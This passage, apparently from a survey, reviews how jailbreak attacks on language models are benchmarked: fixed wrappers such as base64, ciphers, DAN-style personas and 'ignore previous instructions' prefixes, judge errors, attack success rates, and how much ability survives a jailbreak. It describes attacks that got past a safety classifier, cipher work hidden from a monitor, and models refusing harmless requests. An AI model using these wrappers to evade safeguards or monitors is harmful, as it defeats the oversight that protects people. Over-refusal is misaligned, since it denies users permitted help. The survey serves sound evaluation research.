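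Debenedetti and colleagues did not intend AgentDojo to be a fixed set of attacks, because a developer can easily build a defence against any particular string. Testers still use its built-in strings as a fixed set. For example, He and colleagues used them as a static baseline and found that adaptive attacks were more successful.

InjecAgent, another benchmark, has a standard version of each attack and an "enhanced" version, which begins with a statement that the message is important and an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. This prefix strengthened attacks on some earlier agents. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tried both versions on Jev, a model that chooses from a list of actions instead of writing text. The standard version succeeded in 9 of 510 cases and the enhanced version in none.

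Wu and Lim then tested the two parts of the prefix separately, with 2,550 trials for each wording. The attacker's request succeeded 51 times by itself, 56 times with the declaration of importance and never with the order to ignore previous instructions. They don't explain why, and Jev works too differently from a chatbot for the result to carry over directly. But a tester who had used only "ignore previous instructions" would have missed that the plain request sometimes worked.

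## How a test suite turns wrappers into a score

To test a set of fixed wrappers, a program puts each forbidden request into each wrapper, sends the resulting prompts to a target model, saves the replies and passes them to a judge. The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Some of the tester's decisions in this process can change the ASR more than the choice of wrapper does.

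### One run from start to finish

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) divides a run into three steps. First, an attack method turns each request into one or more prompts. For a fixed wrapper, this only means inserting the request into the slot. The target model then replies to each prompt. Finally, a classifier compares each reply with the original, unwrapped request and marks the reply as a success or a failure.

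The target's settings are also part of the test. They include the system prompt, the maximum reply length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, the setting HarmBench uses, the model always picks the most likely token, so a second run should give nearly the same replies. This makes the test easy to repeat and reduces the compute it needs. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next.

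Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the target could generate shifted the ASR by up to 30% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases. A reply that stops early may end before it reaches such a phrase. HarmBench therefore fixes the length at 512 tokens, while *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) uses a default of 150.

### Three percentages from the same replies

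Suppose a tester sends five questions to the provider that forbids advice on eggs, each once without a wrapper and once in each of three wrappers.

| Request | No wrapper | Base64 | Old Tom | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil an egg | Answered | Answered | Answered | Refused |
| Poach an egg | Refused | Answered | Refused | Refused |
| Scramble an egg | Refused | Refused | Answered | Refused |
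| Fry an egg | Refused | Refused | Answered | Refused |
| Pickle an egg | Refused | Refused | Refused | Answered |
| Successes | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Six of the 15 wrapped attempts succeeded, so the ASR per attempt is 40%. The best single wrapper, Old Tom, has an ASR of 60%. Every request got an answer through at least one wrapper, so the ASR per request is 100%. The 40% applies to someone who picks a wrapper at random, the 60% to someone who knows which one works best, and the 100% to someone who tries them all.

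The best wrapper's score is slightly inflated if the tester picks it and measures it on the same five questions, since luck may have helped Old Tom win. It would be fairer to choose the wrapper on one set of requests and measure it on another. HarmBench allows for this by setting aside 100 of its 510 requests for development.

The unwrapped requests are the control. The model explained how to boil an egg with or without a wrapper, so that answer doesn't count as a success for any wrapper. The Old Tom wrapper produced answers to two of the four requests the model refused without a wrapper.

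The control also shows when a wrapper lowers the ASR, as AIM did with Llama 3. Chu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and earlier and found an average ASR of 41% for plain requests and 12% for the same requests in base64. GPT-4 was an exception, at 38% for plain requests and 49% for base64.

### The control needs as many tries as the attack

In the egg example, each request had three chances to succeed with a wrapper but only one without. That comparison is unfair whenever the model's replies are random. If a request has a probability p of success on each independent try, then

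P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if an attack has a 1% chance of success on each try, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 60% over 90 tries, even though the attack itself does not improve.

They also tested this on Llama 2-7B, an old and fairly cautious model, using 50 harmful requests with no wrapper. None succeeded when the model replied once to each. With 100 replies per request at a temperature of 0.8, half the requests got at least one reply that a model-based judge counted as a success, or about 42% based on an informal reading of the replies. Extra tries also help fixed templates. The success rate of DeepInception, a nested science-fiction template, rose from 32% to 66% on the model Vicuna when Nguyen and colleagues allowed five replies per prompt instead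 of one.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to Chu and colleagues' published questions. They sent Llama 2 each plain question 50 times at a very high temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the questions got at least one successful reply. In the original study, the best attack reached 88% on that model after an elaborate search for a good prompt, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a researcher who reports the best of 50 tries for an attack should also report the best of 50 for the plain request.

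Temperature affects the two kinds of ASR differently. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average success rate of a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily. For example, suppose one request has a 40% chance of success per try and another has no chance. The average is 20%, but only the first request can succeed, even with unlimited tries. If a higher temperature gives both a 20% chance, the average stays the same, but both will almost certainly succeed within 49 tries.

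### What the main suites contain

HarmBench has 400 text requests and 110 that include an image. Its first large comparison covered 18 attack methods, including a set of human-written jailbreaks and the plain request. Most of the others search for a prompt automatically. Mazeika and colleagues tried to leave out requests that people often make for harmless reasons, such as asking how to write encryption software. To check whether answers were easy to find online, one of them searched for ten minutes per request. The search found answers to half of a sample from AdvBench, an older set, but to none of a sample of HarmBench requests that come with detailed background material.

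JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests, but pairs each with a harmless one on the same topic. It also archives the exact prompts and replies from each attack for others to reuse. Its original fixed template was AIM, the Machiavelli persona, which succeeded on 90% of requests with Vicuna and none with Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Llama 2 also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, even without a wrapper, so part of its apparent safety was probably over-refusal. The GPT-3.5 version dated from November 2023, when most popular templates stopped working, according to Shen and colleagues.

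JailbreakRadar, the later name of Chu and colleagues' study, covers fixed wrappers more fully than the other two. Its 17 attacks include AIM, two developer-mode prompts, base64, a base64 combination and Zulu. Its weakness is its list of 160 questions. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten questions in the political category, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Another category includes a question about how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Answering that is hardly a safety failure, and questions like this help explain why plain requests had an ASR of 41%.

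The newest of these suites tries to keep up with attacks as researchers publish them. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, use several AI agents to turn a jailbreak paper into working code, which takes 28 minutes on average. They reproduced 30 attacks from papers dated between October 2023 and December 2025 and ran them all on ten models with the same requests and judge. Sixteen of the attacks build a prompt once and never revise it, though some of these paraphrase the request instead of wrapping it. DAN and plain base64 are not on the list. (One attack is called AIM, but it is an obfuscation method from 2025 and has nothing to do with Machiavelli.)

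On average, the reproduced ASRs were only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. That figure is a little misleading, because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. The typical gap was 5.7 points in one direction or the other, and the largest was 20. Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks from the papers alone, without looking at the original code, and the average ASR was 66.5% instead of 86.3%. Details that a paper leaves out, such as when to retry and how exactly to lay out the prompt, can therefore matter a great deal. In a conference presentation, Fang and colleagues summarise the problem as

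ASR = f(dataset, model, judge, protocol)

and advise against comparing two ASRs unless all four match. Their project now has a live leaderboard to which other researchers can submit attacks.

Some tools are frameworks for building tests more than fixed benchmarks. *garak* (2024) presents an open-source scanner that looks for weaknesses in language-model systems. Its design follows that of Nmap, a network scanner. In garak, probes send prompts, generators connect to the target, detectors analyse the replies, and buffs alter the prompts before they reach the target. A harness selects which probes to run and passes the output to the right detectors. PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, has a similar design, in which converters rewrite a prompt, for example into base64, and scorers evaluate the reply. A passing result from tools like these means little unless the tester reports which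 probes and detectors were used.

| Suite | Requests | Fixed wrappers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful | A set of human-written jailbreaks | Llama 2 13B, trained for the task |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful, 100 harmless | AIM | Llama 3 70B with instructions |
| JailbreakRadar | 160, some of them mild | Three personas, base64, a combination, Zulu | GPT-4 with three questions |
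| Jailbreak Foundry | AdvBench | Newer single-prompt attacks | GPT-4o |

### How judges go wrong

The simplest judge has a list of phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", and counts every reply without one as a success. It is free, fast and deterministic, but it can't distinguish harmful instructions from gibberish. Chao and colleagues compared it with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and replies, a third of them harmless. The phrase list agreed with the experts only 56% of the time and marked 64.2% of the failures as successes. Llama 3 70B, given suitable instructions, agreed with them 90.7% of the time.

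Nguyen and colleagues show how much this can distort a comparison of wrappers. They ran eight attacks on three small models and scored the replies with three judges: a check for refusal phrases, a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers, and a language model using the StrongREJECT rubric, which also rates how specific and convincing a reply is.

| Prompt | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Model with rubric |
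|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception template | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |

Translation is the best of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the worst according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna replies picked by the trained classifier's selection step and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model had apparently treated the prompt as a translation exercise. Such a reply contains the request's harmful words and no refusal, but it gives the attacker nothing useful. The classifier gave DeepInception no successes, so it isn't just more lenient than the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the rubric judge against independent human labels either, so its figures aren't a ground truth for assessing the other two.

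Replies to fixed wrappers are especially hard to judge because many wrappers dictate the reply's form. Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that some early studies checked only whether a reply began with a refusal phrase. If Old Tom opens with "Aye, the galley's open!" and then declines to discuss eggs, that method counts the attack as a success. A judge that searches the whole reply for refusal phrases makes the opposite mistake with DAN's double answer, counting the attack as a failure even if only the first answer is a refusal. Mazeika and colleagues therefore recommend testing any judge on replies that refuse and then provide the content anyway, on harmless paragraphs, and on harmful answers to some other request. Many earlier judges failed on these simple cases.

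Judges also differ in what they count as success. HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success, even if the model writes code that doesn't work, because its developers wanted to measure willingness separately from ability. Chu and colleagues' judge requires a reply to pass three tests. Willingness alone is enough to pass one of them, but another requires the reply to contain the requested information.

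Mu compared six judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. JADES, which splits the request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, did best, with accuracies of 92.3% and 95.2%. The StrongREJECT rubric and HarmBench's classifier scored slightly lower. The judging instructions from JailbreakBench did markedly worse, although Mu ran them on a different model from the one Chao and colleagues chose. JADES may have had an advantage on the first set, which came from its developers, but it also did best on the second.

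The second set holds 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 of them (22%) as successful. Mu's figures imply that the judge, using the JailbreakBench instructions, marked about 85 as successful, or 26%. About 30 of those 85 were wrong, and the judge missed about 18 real successes. An ASR can therefore be nearly right while many of the labels behind it are wrong, because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

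They don't cancel equally for every model. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula, in which α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, so one model appears to have an ASR of 60% and the other 46%. Judge errors distort the ASR even more when attacks rarely work. If the true rate is 1%, and a judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, the expected ASR is about 5.9%, mostly from failures counted as successes. Someone therefore needs to read the replies when a well-defended model has a low but nonzero ASR.

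A language model used as a judge can also be manipulated. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, found that inserting fixed text into a poor answer could raise the score such judges gave it. They studied tasks such as translation and coding, not jailbreaks, but a reply that repeats part of an instruction override might also raise its score. Some testers use several judges to reduce the risk, as in the red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which used a panel of five.

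### Seven small models and two judges

A November 2026 study shows many of these problems. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote 50 prompts for each of five families: direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, instruction override and obfuscation. Obfuscation includes base64, ROT13, leetspeak, Pig Latin, spaced-out letters and foreign languages. Each model replied once to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7.

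Their main judge was Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft that was also one of the seven targets. It labelled each reply as harmful, partial, a refusal or confused. Partial replies, which contained some harmful content but with heavy caveats or missing detail, counted towards the ASR. A second, rule-based judge counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a listed phrase or had fewer than 50 characters, and as a success otherwise.

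| Prompts and judge | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4-14B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 46% | 7.7% |
| Role-play | 2% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 6% | 2% | 62% | 14.0% |
| Hypothetical | 18% | 26% | 32% | 56% | 66% | 82% | 94% | 53.4% |
| Override | 2% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 6% | 36% | 8.0% |
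| Obfuscation | 64% | 60% | 62% | 56% | 62% | 60% | 72% | 62.3% |
| All prompts | 17.2% | 18.4% | 20.0% | 26.0% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 62.0% | 29.1% |
| All prompts, fully harmful only | 1.6% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 2.6% |
| All prompts, rule-based judge | 16.8% | 40.8% | 11.2% | 18.4% | 22.4% | 39.6% | 39.6% | 27.0% |

Obfuscation has the highest overall ASR, 62.3%, and is the only family that scored above 50% on every model. But the 62.3% includes partial replies as well as fully harmful ones. Of the 350 obfuscation replies, about 218 counted towards the ASR, but the judge rated only about 25 (7.1%) as fully harmful. Small models often misread encoded text, and a half-decoded reply on a dangerous topic might well look "partial" to another small model. Niloy and Rahaman call the 62.3% provisional. They chose to count partial replies after seeing the results, the judge saw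 only the first 500 characters of each reply, and a preliminary check by a non-expert reader found much less harm.

The direct requests may not be a proper control either. Each family has its own 50 prompts, and the paper doesn't say whether the same requests appear in all five. If they don't, part of the difference between 7.7% and 62.3% could come from the requests rather than the wrappers.

The rule-based judge made Llama-3.1-8B look far less safe than its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, with an ASR of 40.8% against 16.8%. With the main judge, the gap almost disappears (18.4% against 17.2%). Much of the rule-based judge's gap came from mismatched apostrophes. Its list of refusal phrases contained "can't" with a straight apostrophe, but some models wrote "can’t" with a curly one, so the judge missed those refusals and counted them as successes. Niloy and Rahaman found at least 80 such cases among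 the judge's 472 recorded successes, 49 from Llama-3.1-8B and 31 from Llama-3.2-3B. Removing the 49 would lower Llama-3.1-8B's ASR to 21.2% and close about four-fifths of the gap. The judge also counted confused attempts at decoding as successes if they ran past 50 characters.

Across all seven models, the two judges give almost the same ASR, 29.1% and 27.0%, but their results differ on which model is the most vulnerable. A tester who compared only the totals would have missed this and concluded that the rule-based judge worked well.

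Niloy and Rahaman also conclude that size doesn't predict robustness, but their results are too weak to show whether it does. The larger models tended to have lower ASRs, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but with only seven models this could be chance.

### The defence tests

The same study tested four simple defences on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A keyword filter blocked inputs that matched nine patterns typical of jailbreaks. A self-reminder in the system prompt instructed the model to refuse harmful requests whatever their framing or encoding. In the paraphrase defence, the model rewrote the input to remove any adversarial framing, then answered the new version. The last defence was a "perplexity filter". Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, but this filter only estimated oddness from features such as special characters and mixed alphabets.

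| Defence | ASR, Mistral-7B | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% | – |
| Keyword filter | 35% | 25% | 0 of 10 |
| Self-reminder | 10% | 5% | Not measured |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 5% | 0 of 10 |
| Perplexity filter | 50% | 45% | 0 of 10 |

The self-reminder gave the best results and adds only a few tokens per request. But each ASR comes from just 20 prompts, so a single reply accounts for 5 percentage points. Successful attacks on Mistral-7B rose from 10 to 12 with paraphrasing, which is well within chance. The self-reminder's drops of eight successes are harder to explain by chance.

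The larger problem is that all these figures come from the rule-based judge. Curly apostrophes caused that judge more errors on Llama-3.1-8B than on any other model, so some of the 45% without a defence may already have been refusals. If the self-reminder led the model to refuse in words on the judge's list, the measured ASR would fall even though the model was no safer. Running the main judge on the same replies would help settle this.

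The tests for false alarms are also weak. A filter that blocked a quarter of all harmless prompts would still have about a 6% chance of letting ten in a row through. Niloy and Rahaman also didn't measure how often the model refused harmless requests when given the self-reminder, which looked most promising. An instruction to refuse regardless of framing could easily make a model refuse too much.

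## How much ability survives the wrapper

Judges disagree partly because a reply can avoid refusing and still not help the attacker. For example, Old Tom might answer the question about boiling an egg with "Choose your egg, cook it with care and serve it when it is done." That reply is on topic and breaks the captain's ban, but it doesn't teach anyone how to boil an egg.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, sort replies into five classes. The table gives a harmless example of each.

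| Class | Old Tom's reply about boiling an egg |
|---|---|
| Rejective | He declines to discuss eggs |
| Irrelevant | He explains how to make pancakes |
| Unhelpful | He says to cook the egg with care |
| Incorrect | He says to leave it in cold water for ten minutes |
| Successful | He says to boil it for eight minutes, then cool it under the tap |

Five graduate students graded the replies of four models, none newer than GPT-4o mini. By their standard, the widely used judges based on GPT-4 overstated the attack success rate by an average of 27%. A single success rate also doesn't show how attacks fail. PAIR's failures were mostly refusals, while those of another automated attack, ReNeLLM, were mostly unhelpful answers.

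### StrongREJECT

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published finding that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. The original paper included only the beginning of a reply, which seemed to contain dangerous instructions. Souly and colleagues sent the same request three times and printed the full replies. All three began much like the published one, but then gave only generic advice to plan the project, gather materials, and build and test the result.

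They built the StrongREJECT judge, in which a language model decides whether the reply refuses (r = 1 if it does, 0 if not) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. As Nguyen and colleagues write it out, the score is

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply with the lowest rating on both scales. A good egg recipe with s = 4 and c = 5 scores 7/8, or 0.875. The judge is also instructed to treat a reply as a refusal if it offers no specific help.

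Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT and several other judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, checking replies against a list of refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average, and a common GPT-4 judge's scores were 0.21 too high. StrongREJECT's scores were only 0.01 too high, and HarmBench's classifier did about as well.

They then tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, using 313 forbidden requests. Most of the jailbreaks produced poor answers, and only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. But an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged 0.95 on GPT-4o.

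A jailbroken model may answer poorly because of its safety training or because the jailbreak reduces its ability. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that had best suppressed refusals tended to reduce answer quality most. Part of that pattern may be an artefact, because they measured the suppression of refusals with a phrase list, so nonsense also counted as a success. But the drop in exam scores shows that some wrappers make a model worse at its task.

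StrongREJECT's judge rates how convincing a reply is, so an incorrect reply could score well if it sounds confident, such as a recipe with the wrong cooking time. Measuring lost ability more exactly requires questions with known answers.

### The jailbreak tax

Maths problems have known answers, but models don't normally refuse to solve them, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse. They told some models in the system prompt not to answer questions about maths or biology, and fine-tuned others to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to trigger its existing safety training, for example by replacing apples with bombs. They could then jailbreak each model and check its answers.

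They define the jailbreak tax as the fraction of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (base accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / base accuracy

Base accuracy is the model's score before anyone made it refuse. Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. For example, Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Suppose a jailbreak gets it to answer 500 out of 1,000, and 400 of the answers are right. The jailbroken accuracy is 80%, so the tax is

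(93.9 − 80) / 93.9 = 14.8%

The attacker has only 400 correct answers to 1,000 questions, but the other losses are refusals, which the success rate already covers.

The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, varied widely among the eight attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested, and an attack's success rate was a poor predictor of its tax. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of the model answering forbidden questions, reduced accuracy only slightly on Llama 3.1 70B. PAIR reduced it by up to 91% on GSM8K. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related method got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, and the largest drop in accuracy among the attacks was 26%.

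For most attacks, the share of accuracy lost was similarly high from Llama 3.1 8B up to the 405B version, and it did not clearly rise with the difficulty of the maths. PAIR removed over 80% of the 70B model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, and an even larger share on school maths.

These results apply only partly to fixed wrappers, since PAIR has another model rewrite each prompt. If the rewrite drops a number needed to solve a problem, the problem becomes unsolvable. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the rewriting model to change only the context around the question, but such instructions can fail. A fixed wrapper leaves the payload intact, so any loss of ability must arise when the tested model reads the prompt or works out the answer.

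### Twenty-eight wrappers on five Claude models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study from May 2026, measured how much ability models lose under wrappers of this kind. It used 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, professional red teams and published papers. Of these, 19 were ciphers, ranging from leetspeak and Morse code to schemes that turn letters into runes, emoji or chess moves. The other nine used methods such as role-play and injected instructions. A template could apply any of the 28 without a language model.

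The researchers took harmless science questions from five multiple-choice tests and put them inside the wrappers. Four of the tests cover biology and laboratory work, and the fifth, GPQA Diamond, consists of graduate-level science questions. They tried each wrapper with ten ways of asking for the answer, such as telling the model to decode everything first, and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The unwrapped questions got the same ten tries, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

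Their measure of relative loss resembles the jailbreak tax but counts every question:

relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the wrapper / accuracy without it)

A refusal or a failure to decode the question therefore counts as a wrong answer. In the Llama example above, 400 correct answers out of 1,000 would give a relative loss of 57.4%, compared with a tax of 14.8%. Figures from the two studies are not directly comparable.

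| Claude model | GPQA Diamond, no wrapper | GPQA Diamond, average wrapper | Average relative loss, all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

The loss falls steadily from the weakest model to the strongest. Opus 4.6's 7.7% loss comes mostly from one test, on planning DNA cloning, where the wrappers cut its accuracy from 97.0% to 73.2%. Its average loss on the other four tests was about 3.5%. The last two rows are for the same model with different limits on reasoning before it answers, so the amount of reasoning allowed also affects the loss.

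The simplest wrappers, such as leetspeak, base64 and Morse code, barely reduced the stronger models' ability, though averages over 28 wrappers obscure this. If one of these models answers a forbidden question in base64, its answer is likely to be about as good as it would have been in plain English.

This seems to contradict the finding of Nikolić and colleagues that larger models lose no less ability than smaller ones. Differences between the attacks may explain this, since a more capable model can learn to read a difficult cipher but can't recover information that a rewriting model has deleted. The two studies also used different model families, and the Llama models date from 2024.

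### Where the loss comes from

Much of the loss of ability in the Anthropic study came from models failing to decode the question. In three of the models' replies to GPQA Diamond, decoding success correlated with accuracy at 0.793. Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

Models also lost more ability when the wrapped prompts were longer. The number of tokens a wrapper added had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the loss, and the relationship held separately for ciphers and for other wrappers. Once the researchers controlled for length, they detected no effect from how strange the text looked, as measured by its perplexity. A long, monotonous encoding therefore seems to reduce ability more than a short, bizarre one.

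The loss also depended on how much reasoning a test required. To estimate this, the researchers compared each model's accuracy on unwrapped questions when it answered immediately and when it could reason first. Reasoning added about 1 percentage point on a test of biological knowledge and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. The average relative loss across the models was 12.0% on the first and 21.8% on the second. For three of the models, ranking the five tests by how much reasoning helped gave almost the same order as ranking them by loss. Haiku 4.5 had large losses on all five, probably because it often failed before it could begin to reason. Five tests are too few to establish this relationship, especially as they also differ in subject and length.

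Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), in *All Code, No Thought*, found that models can translate a cipher accurately and still reason badly when they have to write their working in it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* cites this as a sign that the loss of ability comes from the reasoning and not from poor comprehension. Its own decoding results suggest that comprehension matters too, at least for weaker models. The two explanations could both be right if weaker models have trouble understanding the encoded question, while stronger models have trouble only when they must also write their working in cipher. A model with a separate space to think in plain language can avoid the second problem, which may be one reason maximum thinking helped Opus 4.6.

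A small experiment with agents supports the same conclusion. Researchers gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that involved searching the web and delegating work to other copies of the model. By default, the agent decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain text, which a monitor could easily read. When the researchers told it to keep working in cipher, it complied only part of the time. Across nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, its scores fell by an average of 40%, far more than on single questions, though with ROT13 they fell by only 1.7%. These results are preliminary, since an attacker might find better ways to adapt a wrapper to an agent.

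### Getting past the classifier

An attacker facing a hosted Claude model also has to get past a safety classifier. The Anthropic researchers put 25 harmful biology requests into each wrapper, sent them to the three models that have this protection, and checked whether the classifier blocked the exchange. It stopped most of the wrappers almost every time. A few complex ones often got through, and some of these reduced the model's ability by about a third. One attack, which a program had optimized against the classifier, got through at least 92% of the time and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. Further optimization against the classifier did not increase the loss.

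With 25 requests, each one accounts for 4 percentage points. An exchange that the classifier lets through isn't necessarily harmful, because the model may have refused or misunderstood the question. The study measured ability on a different set of questions, so multiplying the two figures would not give the share of harmful requests that receive a good answer. The wrapper might also get past the classifier in the same cases where it confuses the model.

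The study is also limited to Claude models, though the researchers expect the trend to hold for other models. Its main results rest on the assumption that a wrapper damages answers to harmful questions as much as answers to harmless ones. A model might do worse on the harmful questions if its safety training still makes it hesitate or leave things out.

### The tax in a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches one for an AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm. A red team tries to get harmful requests answered, and the developer grades each reply from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unrestricted model would give). The developer then estimates how much time an attacker would need and how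 many attackers would give up.

Those grades should reflect the jailbreak tax. If a jailbreak garbles half of every recipe, its replies should score lower than those of a jailbreak that leaves recipes intact. The developer is then measuring the loss on the requests that matter, in replies the red team has actually obtained. Anthropic's testers use a cruder version of this idea. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor to the earlier classifier paper, counts a reply as harmful if it meets at least half as many of the grading criteria as the unprotected model's reply, so a reply can lose a good deal of detail and still count.

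Developers have much less reason to assume that future jailbreaks will cause a similar loss of ability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that one attack cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3%, but a second attack of the same general type left it at 49%. An attacker can choose the second, or look for a third that reduces accuracy even less. The optimized attack in the later study shows that such attacks exist, and the researchers conclude that safety cases for the most capable models should not rely on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of ability.

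The relative loss can also mislead because it compares a jailbroken model only with the same model without a wrapper, while an attacker's capability depends on how much ability remains. With an average wrapper, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking still scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did with no wrapper.

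## What fixed wrappers achieve against 2026 models, alone and combined

Old wrappers used alone almost always fail against the best-defended models of 2026. A single unchanged template still jailbreaks some other models released this year, and combinations of familiar tricks jailbreak others.

### Six wrappers on two Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a paper from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Franco (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with 7,826 harmful requests. Franco put each request into six static wrappers from h4rm3l, the jailbreak language of Doumbouya and colleagues: base64, a character cipher, payload splitting, a DAN-style persona, a Wikipedia-article format and a set of examples placed before the request. This made 46,956 attempts on each model.

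For comparison, Franco also had an uncensored open model write attacks for each request. In one-shot persuasion, this attacker model rewrites the request once, for instance as an appeal to authority, without seeing the target's reply. In tree search, it writes several prompts, keeps the most promising and refines them based on the target's replies, for up to three steps. Fable 5.1 came out later, and Franco ran only these two attacks on it at full scale.

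| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six static wrappers | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |

One model flagged possible successes during the attack, and a panel of five models from different companies then voted on them. A reply counted as a success if at least four of the five judged it harmful. Across the whole study, Gemini 3.8 Flash called 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four judges each called between 58% and 67% harmful. Many of the confirmed successes therefore depended on those four all agreeing.

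The panel could reject false successes but could not recover real ones that the first model had missed, so the rates are lower bounds. Judges also need to read whole replies, because about a fifth of the confirmed replies sampled from Fable 5.1 opened with a refusal or a caution but then supplied the content. A judge that saw only the first 500 characters, like the one Niloy and Rahaman used, could easily have mistaken such a reply for a refusal.

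The table's percentages overstate tree search's advantage over the static wrappers because the rows have different denominators. For the wrappers, an attempt is one request in one wrapper, while for tree search it is a whole search on one request. On Opus 4.8, tree search looks 50 times as successful. But if the wrappers' 80 successes all came from different requests, an attacker who tried all six wrappers on every request would have succeeded on 1.0% of the 7,826 requests, and tree search would be only about eight times as successful. On Fable 5, the same correction cuts the ratio from about 140 to about 23, which is still a large advantage. The true ratios are higher if several wrappers worked on the same requests.

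Franco doesn't report a success rate for the requests without a wrapper, so the wrappers may have raised it, lowered it or made no difference. Some of the requests are for things like medical or financial advice, which a model might give without a wrapper. The category that includes these requests accounted for 10 of the 80 successes on Opus 4.8, compared with 21 for cybersecurity and 17 for child safety.

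### When a static attack is not a wrapper

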